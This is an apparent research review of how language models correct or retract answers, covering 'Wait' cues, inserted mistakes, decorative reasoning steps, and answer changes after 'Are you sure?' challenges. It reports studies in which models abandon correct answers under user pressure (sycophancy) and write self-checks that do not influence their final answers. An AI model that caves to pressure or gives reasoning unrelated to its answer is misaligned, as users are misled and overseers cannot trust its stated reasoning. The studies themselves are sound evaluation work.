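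To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Part of this drop occurred because the model became worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three sets, which also reduces the ratio used to measure the blind spot. But the main change was that the model corrected more errors in its own turn, up from 1.9% to 36.3% on school maths. Over 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning more maths. This is good evidence that training can remove most of the blind spot, but weaker evidence that a lack of corrections in earlier training caused it.

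A bigger problem for the claims about "Wait" is that every item in Tsui's test contains an error, so the test measures how many wrong answers a model fixes after the word but not how many right answers it would abandon. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model could get all of those right by rejecting every answer and choosing the other number. The maths problems are a better test because rejecting an answer doesn't supply the correct one.

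An experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, does include right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They gave it maths problems and cryptic crossword clues, then queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

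Accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 percentage points. On the crosswords it rose by only 0.45 points. The published accuracies and counts of changed answers also show what happened to right and wrong answers separately:

| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50,574 of about 216,900 (23%) | 23,500 of about 103,100 (23%) |
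| Crosswords | 5,380 of about 75,100 (7%) | 5,004 of about 8,100 (62%) |

The model changed right maths answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its overall accuracy rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, a model that started with mostly right answers would have become less accurate.

Some of the changes in both directions are noise, because the researchers sampled most of the answers with some randomness. Noise alone wouldn't raise average accuracy, so the cue helped with maths. The model may have some ability to tell right from wrong despite the equal rates, since it could have replaced many wrong answers with other wrong answers, which aren't included in the table. Still, these results give little reason to think that a model reconsiders selectively just because the text contains "Wait".

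The cue produced larger gains on the fifth of answers with the highest average entropy, where the model was least certain. That suggests adding the cue only to uncertain answers, although section 2's results on token probabilities indicate that many errors come with high certainty.

### Inserted mistakes and off-topic text

Models can also start a correction without a cue when what they have written conflicts with something else in the context. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) tested this on seven open models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Llama 3.1 405B then altered the working, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it were its own.

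In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The altered working used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then referred back to the 1.2 in the problem and corrected the rate to $12.

The researchers repeated the test with openings that a different model had written, so that all seven models continued from the same altered text. These are some of the results for school maths:

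| Model | Without an inserted mistake | Mistake in the model's own opening | Mistake in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Only the last two are reasoning models. The larger non-reasoning models still recovered from about four in ten mistakes, sometimes using the same "Wait" or "Hold on" as reasoning models. Command R7B could solve 88% of the problems on its own, but rarely recovered once its working contained a mistake.

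QwQ's knowledge of school maths was the same in both conditions, but it recovered far less often when it had to continue from another model's writing. Silver and colleagues read the replies and found that QwQ switched to its usual self-checking style only if the opening was in a suitable style. For this model, the style of the preceding text itself triggers correction. DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no such dependence.

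Inserted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes they inserted were probably unlike anything the tested models would have written. Some also contradict the wording of the problem, as in Eliza's case, so a model can correct them by rereading the question, without recalling any fact.

Irrelevant text alone can also make a model restart its reply, though it usually doesn't. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ran a control in which a model's reply began with a passage unrelated to the user's question. The model broke off and restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 ordinary runs, which had no off-topic passage and no change to the activations.

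### What "wait" does in long reasoning

Reasoning models have a small blind spot on Tsui's test, and in some cases a negative one. A version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on maths errors in its own turn than on the same errors in the user's. QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" for 72.5% of the school maths errors. But somebody else placed all these errors there, so the results don't show whether a "wait" in the middle of a model's own reasoning is a response to a mistake.

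*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the candidate answers in such reasoning. The study collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight open reasoning models, working on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and they classified each reflection by whether the answers before and after it were right or wrong.

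Over 90% of reflections ended with the answer they had started from, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate answers.

These numbers slightly understate how useful reflection is. The 2% is a share of all reflections, and most of them couldn't have helped because the model had already found the right answer. Suppose a model's first candidate is right on 70 problems out of 100 and its final answer is right on 73. It has corrected a net three of its 30 wrong answers, or 10%, which is low recall but well above 2%.

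The method also leaves out corrections made before the first candidate answer. A model that writes "wait" halfway through a calculation and fixes a sign has corrected itself, but Kang and colleagues count the whole calculation as the first try. Their finding concerns checks of a finished answer, and it is strong evidence that models mostly confirm the answer they already have. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which need checking more.

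Kang and colleagues found that training on reasoning full of reflections improves models mainly by making their first answers more accurate. They cut the training examples off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, while keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest version were on average 4.05 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better correction for 0.3. The longer examples may improve first answers because they reach the same answer in several ways.

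**Changes of approach.** A "wait" that leads to a different method might be more valuable than one that leads to a check. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for such shifts in over a million reasoning texts, which they collected from small models at many points during training. They had GPT-4o label whether the model abandoned one strategy for another, a stricter test than looking for the word "wait", and only 6.31% of the texts passed.

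Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in 2.57% of the texts with a shift and 16.44% of the rest, but pooling the tasks made shifts look much worse than they were. About five in six shifts came from Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid, and the model almost never solved those puzzles with or without a shift.

The maths results are more informative. Accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, a difference of 18 percentage points. Hard problems may lead to both shifts and wrong answers, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared texts about the same problem, which reduced the difference to about 8 points. The crossword results are inconclusive because one analysis puts accuracy 10.5 points higher with a shift and another puts it 6.2 points lower.

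Even the 8-point difference doesn't show that changing approach does harm. A model that has gone wrong has more reason to change approach than one that is doing well, so shifts would be more common in failing attempts even if every shift improved the odds of success. The result is still evidence against the idea that a visible change of mind is a sign of success. It could also reflect weak tracking, in which models shift more often when they have gone wrong but seldom recover.

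There was also no sign that shifts reliably helped when the model was uncertain. Among the fifth of maths texts with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without. In the other four-fifths, the difference was 22.9 points.

The same pattern may not hold for larger reasoning models. The paper includes DeepSeek-R1 but gives conflicting rates of shifts for it, no more than 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

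**Checks the model doesn't use.** A written check can also fail to influence the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of individual reasoning steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. After each change, they made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence in the answer it had reached with the full, unaltered reasoning.

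They did this twice for each step. The first time, they left the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed. The second time, they altered the earlier steps too, to see whether the step could lead the model to its answer without their support. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

For example, suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, and the score is 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning altering it makes almost no difference either way.

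On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. These are recent models, and Kimi-K2.6 is very large, so the problem isn't limited to the small models used in most of this research. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

In one demonstration, the researchers altered numbers in the earlier reasoning but left a correct self-check in place. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In cases like this, they then steered the activations at the check's tokens, using a vector derived from steps with high and low scores. In the best setting, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases, so steering could get the model to use correct information that was already in the text.

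A low score doesn't prove that a step was pointless when the model wrote it. If the model has already worked out the answer internally, writing out even an accurate calculation may not change it. The method also depends on altering numbers, which suits arithmetic better than a remark such as "let me reconsider". But the method does show that a model can write a sound check and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it, so a reader can't assume that a correction in the reasoning affected the answer.

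### Corrections as a habit of style

Some apparent corrections don't retract anything the model has claimed. Chatbots often write sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Nobody had called it a mere course, and the chatbot rejects that description only to introduce a grander one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) links this habit to epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which speakers return to their own words to strengthen, soften or withdraw them. Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, noted that pretending to regret a remark could make a speech seem unprepared and the speaker less calculating.

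Boggia counted constructions such as "not X but Y" in texts by people and by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words and the people 8.2 times. If the models were using these constructions to correct themselves, one might expect more of them in informal answers, where people often qualify what they have just said.

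The evidence for these differences is weak. Boggia compared seven kinds of writing and acknowledges that neither result would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The human speeches are also much older than the models' texts. In addition, an automatic search for such phrases can't easily distinguish a correction from an ordinary contrast. When Boggia checked a similar search tool for Italian by hand, 82% of its hits in model-written text were genuine, but only 17% in human text. If the English tool has the same weakness, the human rates are too high, so the real gap is larger in speeches and smaller in informal answers.

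A second experiment gives better evidence that this is a matter of style. Boggia asked the same three models for speeches in Italian, then repeated the request with an added line telling them to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. The rate fell 72%, from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words. The added line contained no information about the subject of the speech, so most of these "corrections" can't have depended on what the models knew about it.

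Boggia accepts that a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" can affect a model's reasoning by making different continuations more likely, but he doubts that anything inside the model corresponds to changing its mind. Tsui's results support the point about phrases, since adding "Wait" improves answers in models that would not have written it themselves. Boggia's doubt is harder to accept as a general claim, because Yang and Jia could make a model retract or keep an answer by changing its momentary belief, with no correction word in the prompt. At least some retractions therefore depend on an internal state as well as on the words that introduce them.

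## Retraction after a user's challenge or a request to check

A model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, and the user might reply "Are you sure?", "I think it's Theodore Roosevelt" or "She was born in Chicago." The model may switch to Roosevelt in all three cases, but for different reasons. The Chicago reply gives a fact that rules Clinton out. The Roosevelt reply is also evidence, but it is only as reliable as the user's knowledge of politicians. "Are you sure?" gives no information about birthplaces and at most suggests that something is wrong.

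A model may also switch because its training has made it agree with users whether or not they are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Or it may have been close to choosing Roosevelt the first time, so a second look is enough to change its answer. The switch looks the same in each case, so researchers have to vary the challenge and count how many right and wrong answers change to tell the causes apart.

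### Why fixing more mistakes can lower accuracy

Suppose a user challenges every answer a model gives. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, w the share of its wrong answers that it makes right, and r the share of its right answers that it makes wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and, when challenged or asked to check, corrects 30% of its wrong answers but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it corrects six of the 20 wrong ones and spoils eight of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the model corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. To break even, a model with initial accuracy a has to correct wrong answers at a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it spoils right ones. This ratio rises with initial accuracy, from four at 80% to 19 at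 95%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula and measured both rates for 11 models. They call the share of right answers that a model keeps (1 − r) its confidence, and w its critique. In their main test they simply asked the question again, with the first answer still in view. These are some of their results, with r calculated from the confidence figures:

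| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Right made wrong (r) | Wrong made right (w) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3% | 11.6% | 49.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 85.0% | 18.3% | 52.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, school maths | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, school maths | 95.7% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MMLU | 47.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 47.9% |

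GPT-4 Turbo corrected half of its wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, but its accuracy still fell by two points because it also changed correct answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek 7B changed hardly any answers, so its stable accuracy isn't a sign of good judgement.

The formula can't show why a particular answer changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may keep a wrong answer because it tends not to change its answers or because the question is too hard for it. Some changes are also random, because the measurements reflect the probability of each answer, not only the most likely one.

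### What "Are you sure?" adds to asking again

Yang and colleagues also varied the request for one model, Llama 3 8B. In one version, the user said the answer was probably right and asked the model to refine it. In another, the user asked "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider. The results on BoolQ are the easiest to interpret because its questions are yes/no, so a model that abandons a wrong answer switches to the right one. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and d′, introduced in section 2, measures how well the model separates wrong answers from right ones.

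| What the user writes | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Change in accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is probably right | 8.9% | 3.9% | +0.9 points | 0.42 |
| The question again | 29.8% | 14.0% | +2.5 points | 0.55 |
| "Are you sure?" | 62.3% | 45.4% | −4.8 points | 0.43 |

The model abandoned 45% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 4% after a reassuring message. Its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones was poor throughout and hardly changed, so the challenge mainly made it more likely to switch answers. Asking "Are you sure?" also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on school maths and four on MMLU, where repeating the question had raised it.

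So most of the extra changes here come from what the question implies or from deference to the person asking it, and this experiment can't separate the two. Real doubt probably also contributes, since the model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every wording.

Training can make a model more selective about which answers it changes, provided the examples include right answers to keep as well as wrong ones to fix. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on examples in which the first answer was wrong and the second right. On BoolQ, it then changed nearly every answer, fixing 98.9% of its wrong answers but keeping only 1.3% of its right ones. When they added examples of right answers to keep, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0% on the second attempt, and d′ was 1.18, compared with 0.52 for ordinary fine-tuning.

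### Evidence or deference

How much should a model change its mind when somebody disagrees? The latitude experiments by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues give a standard to compare with, because the advice from the fictitious second model came with a stated accuracy. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and q the adviser's stated accuracy, then after the adviser disagrees the confidence should be:

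new confidence = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

A model that is 80% confident in its answer and hears disagreement from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. It should switch only if its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

Gemma 3 12B switched far more readily than that. When the experimenters hid its first answer and the adviser was 50% accurate, it was more likely than not to switch if its confidence was below 0.77. The threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%. With two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, and the experimenters said so in the prompt. The 50% adviser therefore gave the model no evidence, but the model still gave up answers it was quite confident in.

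Averaged over all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount (1.10 times). Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry is evidence that sycophancy isn't the whole explanation, because a model that simply defers should also overreact to agreement.

The experimenters also argue that Gemma favors its own answer. With opposing advice, it switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. With no advice and a visible answer, it never switched. The effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the visible answer to a different model, so a preference for any visible answer can't explain it. Gemma wasn't blindly copying, either. When the experimenters replaced its answer with the wrong one in a very easy task, picking the even number out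 of two, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

These results make it unlikely that deference explains everything, but they don't show how much deference matters in ordinary chats. The adviser wasn't a user, and a model might respond quite differently to a person it is supposed to help. The prompt also explicitly allowed the model to change its answer, which may have encouraged switching in every condition.

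Two papers from 2026 suggest that the content of a challenge often matters more than the person behind it. *Not One Belief* separated the user's stance ("I think you're wrong") from the alternative answer the user names, and found that for short factual answers the named alternative accounted for almost all of the effect. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a wrong answer moved the model in 91.6% of cases when it appeared without any speaker and in 51.3% when it came from a named speaker. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be a response to seeing another answer in the text.

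Some tests, such as SycEval, count answer changes as sycophancy. SycEval's challenger disputes the model's answer in four increasingly forceful ways, from plain contradiction to an invented citation. The overall sycophancy rate includes any resulting change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats accepting a valid correction the same as giving in to pressure. SycEval does report the two kinds of change separately, so its results can still supply both sides of the accuracy formula. But even a change from right to wrong doesn't show why the model changed its answer. It may have given in to pressure, or it may have believed the invented citation, which would be good evidence if it were real.

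### Finding an error and fixing it

A model asked to check its answer has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and produce a better answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to measure these abilities separately on 500 of the harder problems from a school maths set. All the tests used solutions that the models had got wrong.

| Model | Labelled as incorrect | Fixed after a request to check | Fixed with the model's own hint about where the error was | Fixed within three rounds |
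|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) | 90 (61%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed at least 28 solutions that it had not labelled as incorrect when asked directly. It probably solved those problems again and happened to do better, without first recognising a mistake. A model can therefore improve its answer without relying on any knowledge about its first one.

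The gains from repeated rounds support the same conclusion, because repetition alone could account for nearly all of the improvement in GPT-3.5 and Claude. If each round had the same chance of success as a single request to check, three independent attempts would succeed at least once on 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's. The actual figures were 68% and 61%.

GPT-3.5's high detection rate is harder to interpret. Li gave the models no correct solutions to judge, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. The test of whether models can locate errors is indirect, because the models wrote the hints themselves and Li didn't check whether the hints pointed to the right step. The hints may have hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude simply by being wrong. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's count rose from five to eight.

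Li's main claim is that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because those errors are "deeper", meaning the model has misread the problem rather than just slipped in a calculation. This is plausible, since redoing the arithmetic won't help a model that has set up the wrong sum. But the claim rests on DeepSeek's 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, so the evidence about depth depends on the ability being tested.

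### Fixed options and free answers

The form of the question also affects how often answers change. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models the same questions with and without a list of options. One set of questions involved ambiguous pronouns and the other common misconceptions. The models then reviewed their answers for up to five rounds, following an instruction that didn't suggest any error.

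Without a list of options, the models changed their answers often. Many of the early changes were improvements, but in later rounds the models increasingly changed right answers to wrong ones. With a list, they mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong, so both w and r in the accuracy formula were lower.

Rahmani and colleagues attribute the stability to "logit inertia", meaning that an option with a low initial score rarely overtakes the favourite. They inferred this from how seldom the answers changed, and didn't track the scores from round to round. The explanation is consistent with Gemma keeping its answer when that answer was visible and it received no advice. But part of the difference may come from marking. A program can reliably match a letter, while a language model has to judge a free answer, and a small change of wording might turn a pass into a fail even if the meaning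 stays the same.

None of these models was very large, and the strongest was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison is still a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests, which may make models look less likely to change their answers than they are in conversation.

### Which answers change

In the latitude experiments, Gemma's rate of switching answers fell steeply as its initial confidence rose, as we would expect if the changes came from real doubt. A model of this relationship fitted to general-knowledge questions also described Gemma's behaviour on maths problems well.

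*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* found a much weaker link between a model's initial confidence and whether it changed its answer, with a median AUROC of only 0.62. In the condition with no speaker, models changed between 52% and 70% of the answers to which they had first given a probability above 0.99. After abandoning a right answer, they gave the new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92, so high confidence after a challenge doesn't indicate that the new answer is correct.

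A difference in scale may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues adjusted Gemma's probabilities to match its accuracy, and with two options their adjustment turns a raw 0.99 into about 0.80. Gemma may therefore give up an answer quite easily even when it looks nearly certain. But rescaling doesn't change the order of answers to a two-option question, so it can't explain the low AUROC. A more likely reason is that the latitude results are averages over groups of answers with similar confidence, and a smooth trend in those averages can leave a lot of uncertainty about any single answer.

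*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' answers with counterarguments written by the same model or by other models. The answers that models abandoned had been longer and contained more hedging than the ones they kept. The counterarguments that failed to change an answer were, on average, more confident than those that succeeded. The hedging may reflect real doubt, but difficult questions probably lead to longer and more cautious answers anyway, so this doesn't show that hedging itself makes an answer unstable.

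In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged six models in eight ways, including a bare "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and a false show of agreement with a wrong answer. They challenged only answers that were right at first, so the experiment measures how often models abandon right answers but not how often they abandon wrong ones. When all eight challenges came one after another in a single conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 76.7% after the first to 57.6% after the last, while GPT-4o's fell from 74.7% to 71.9%.

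GPT-4o's average confidence stayed near 0.97 or higher in almost every round, although only about 71% of its answers were right. The researchers conclude that confidence is closely related to whether the model keeps its answers. But they compared averages for whole rounds, which can't show whether the model changed the answers it was less confident in.

They also tried writing each answer's confidence score into the conversation, and average accuracy rose to 74.8%. The scores might help the model tell firm answers from doubtful ones. But when nearly all the scores are high, they may just lead the model to stand by every answer, which would raise accuracy on a test with no wrong initial answers.

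None of these experiments properly checks whether the model knew the answer. *Firm or Fickle?* treats a right first answer as proof of knowledge, but with four options some right answers are lucky guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, GPT-4o's initial accuracy of 78% implies that about 9% of its right answers were guesses. For Llama 3.3 70B, at 65%, the figure is about 18%. A model that drops a lucky guess after a challenge hasn't abandoned anything it knew. A better test would first ask about each fact several times in separate conversations, as Simhi and colleagues did for their trivia questions, and then challenge the answers.

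### From early failures to current models

In their influential 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models rarely improved their reasoning when asked to review it without outside feedback, and often made it worse. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which sets r to zero in the accuracy formula. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues also found no convincing success from prompting alone, except in tasks where checking is unusually easy, but they found better results with reliable external feedback or large-scale training.

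That verdict is now too general. Asking again improved several of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, and some newer results show a model changing its answers selectively. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model went from 169 right answers to 174 after being asked "Are you sure?" It corrected seven wrong answers and abandoned two right ones. Another corrected ten and abandoned nine. A third fell from 133 right answers to 67. The same question can slightly improve one model's accuracy and greatly reduce another's, and a single result for "language models" would hide this difference.

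Reasoning effort also matters, at least in a small test of GPT-5. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) used two scenarios with multiple-choice answers. GPT-5 showed little sycophancy in either (an index of at most 0.10). In one scenario, however, its stubbornness index was 0.76 at the minimal reasoning setting and no more than 0.05 at higher settings. A model with low sycophancy can therefore still refuse good corrections.

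Newer models still sometimes give in to pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview with questions about images. The model gave sycophantic answers in about 17% of single-turn tests and 24% of longer conversations. The single-turn rate was 25.7% on questions about pathology images but 0.9% on another set, so an overall rate is a poor predictor of how the model will behave on a given subject.

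Developers' sycophancy scores may not measure how readily a model retracts an answer when challenged. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an Anthropic audit that looked for unprompted praise, agreement and contrition. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 1.77 for Opus 5. A model could do well on this audit and still drop a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?"

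## True statements withdrawn when the context changes

A model can also withdraw a true statement that nobody has questioned, just because unrelated claims come before it. Dies and colleagues tested this with a framework called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). In the median model, 100 claims about invented cities undid about half of the correct judgements about real cities.

The study used 21 open models, none of them reasoning models, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They have 3 to 72 billion parameters and were released between February 2024 and March 2025. Nine are base models, which were not trained as chat assistants. The other 12 are chat models, two of which specialise in medicine.

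### What P-StaT measures

The statements come from three domains and follow fixed templates. City Locations has sentences such as "The city of X is located in Y." Medical Indications has sentences about drugs being "indicated for the treatment of" some condition, and Word Definitions has sentences about words being a type, an instance or a synonym of something else. All three include negated sentences, so some true statements deny that a city is in a certain country.

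P-StaT compares two sets of true statements. Call the ones that a model judges true at baseline B₀, and the ones it judges true after the change B₁. The withdrawn statements are those in B₀ but not in B₁, and the withdrawal rate is their share of B₀:

withdrawal rate = |B₀ \ B₁| ÷ |B₀|

Suppose a model is given 100 true statements and judges 80 of them true. After the context changes, it still judges 50 of those 80 true, along with five of the 20 it had missed before. It has withdrawn 30 statements, so its withdrawal rate is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375. The five new ones, called "expansions", don't offset the withdrawals. A statement counts as withdrawn whether the new verdict is "false" or "neither".

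The idea draws partly on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who argued that a rational belief should survive justified changes in the surrounding evidence. A list of claims about invented cities is hardly evidence about where a real city is, so it gives a model that has learned the answer no good reason to change it.

Dies and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the behavioural version, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether a statement was true, false or neither, and read its answer from the probabilities of the three option letters. They asked the question once on its own and once after 100 other statements.

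The probe version adds no text. The researchers record the model's activations for each statement and train a linear probe to separate true statements from the rest. They then relabel a group of statements that are neither true nor false as "true" and retrain the probe on the same activations, so only the labels differ. Finally, they count how many of the actually true statements the new probe classifies as not true.

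Both versions use the same kinds of added or relabelled material:

- **Synthetic** statements are about names that a program generated and the researchers checked against databases and web searches, to make sure that nothing real shared them. The program built one set, Synthetic (TF), from letter patterns in the true and false statements, and another, Synthetic (Fi), from patterns in the fictional ones.
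- **Fictional** statements are about things from known stories, such as the city of Quahog in Rhode Island, from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The medical ones use fictional drugs and diseases, and the word definitions use Roald Dahl's made-up words and two invented languages, Dothraki and Na'vi. Fictional (T) includes only statements that are true within their story.
- **Noise** is a control. In the behavioural test it consists of true statements from the other domains, so a question about a city might follow a list of facts about drugs. In the probe test it consists of random activations with the same average and spread as the real ones.

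### Half of the correct judgements disappear

For cities, the median withdrawal rates were 0.51 and 0.53 after the two kinds of Synthetic statements, but only 0.27 and 0.17 after the two kinds of Fictional ones. For word definitions, they were 0.49 and 0.67 after Synthetic statements and 0.34 and 0.29 after Fictional ones. Synthetic contexts often led to more withdrawals than Noise contexts, whose statements were true but off topic.

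This order held when the researchers shortened the context to 50 or 20 statements. It also stayed mostly the same when they replaced the empty baseline with a list of true statements, so the difference between Synthetic and Fictional contexts doesn't come simply from putting a long list before the question.

But for word definitions, the two Synthetic rates are 0.18 apart, while the lower one is only 0.15 above the higher Fictional rate. The models should never have seen the names in either Synthetic set, so something besides unfamiliarity, perhaps the spelling of the names, must affect how many statements a model withdraws.

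An earlier version of the study, with 16 of the 21 models, gives counts that help explain these rates. The percentages here are pooled across models rather than medians. "Newly judged true" is the share of statements missed at baseline that the models judged true after the change.

| Domain | Judged true at baseline | Withdrawn, Synthetic | Withdrawn, Fictional | Newly judged true, Synthetic | Newly judged true, Fictional |
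|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 6,132 of 10,000 (61%) | 59% | 43% | 15% | 30% |
| Medical | 4,491 of 10,896 (41%) | 66% | 60% | 13% | 30% |
| Words | 3,995 of 9,888 (40%) | 53% | 45% | 28% | 27% |

Medical statements had the highest withdrawal rates and the smallest difference between Synthetic and Fictional contexts, at six percentage points. When the researchers used only fictional claims that were true in their story, the medical withdrawal rate was 62%, and the difference narrowed to four points.

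At baseline, these models labelled only about 40% of the statements about medicine and words as true, when choosing among the three options at random would have labelled a third of them true. Many of the judgements they later "withdrew" may therefore have been closer to guesses than beliefs.

The figures for words are especially close to what guessing would produce. After the Synthetic statements, the models judged 36% of all the true word statements true. If their second verdict had been unrelated to their first, they would have withdrawn 64% of B₀, but they withdrew 53%, so the first verdict carried over a little. Part of that link may come from pooling the models, because a model that tends to answer "true" will do so both times.

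### The probe hardly moves

The median withdrawal rates for the probe were all below 0.08. These are the counts for all 21 models together, based on 600 to 681 true statements per model in each domain:

| Relabelled as true | Cities (of 12,391) | Medical (of 12,679) | Words (of 10,301) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (TF) | 97 (0.8%) | 384 (3.0%) | 522 (5.1%) |
| Synthetic (Fi) | 112 (0.9%) | 396 (3.1%) | 586 (5.7%) |
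| Fictional | 271 (2.2%) | 237 (1.9%) | 528 (5.1%) |
| Fictional (T) | 217 (1.8%) | 252 (2.0%) | 500 (4.9%) |
| Noise | 241 (1.9%) | 389 (3.1%) | 495 (4.8%) |

Unfamiliar material does not appear to be what destabilises a model's sense of truth, because the Synthetic rows don't consistently have the highest counts. For cities, relabelling Synthetic (TF) statements led to 97 lost judgements, compared with 271 for Fictional ones. For words, the two counts are nearly equal. Only the medical statements show more losses for Synthetic than for Fictional, and there random numbers led to as many losses as Synthetic statements.

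Random activations have no familiar or unfamiliar content, so the Noise row gives a rough idea of how many judgements the probe loses when some of its labels are wrong. The count for Synthetic (Fi) words is slightly above that level, and no other Synthetic count is clearly above it. The probe results therefore give little support to the claim that unfamiliar content is especially disruptive. They also show that the boundary between true and not true is fairly robust, since relabelling a whole class of statements moved few real truths across it. The order of the conditions was similar when the researchers used the layers just before and after their chosen ones.

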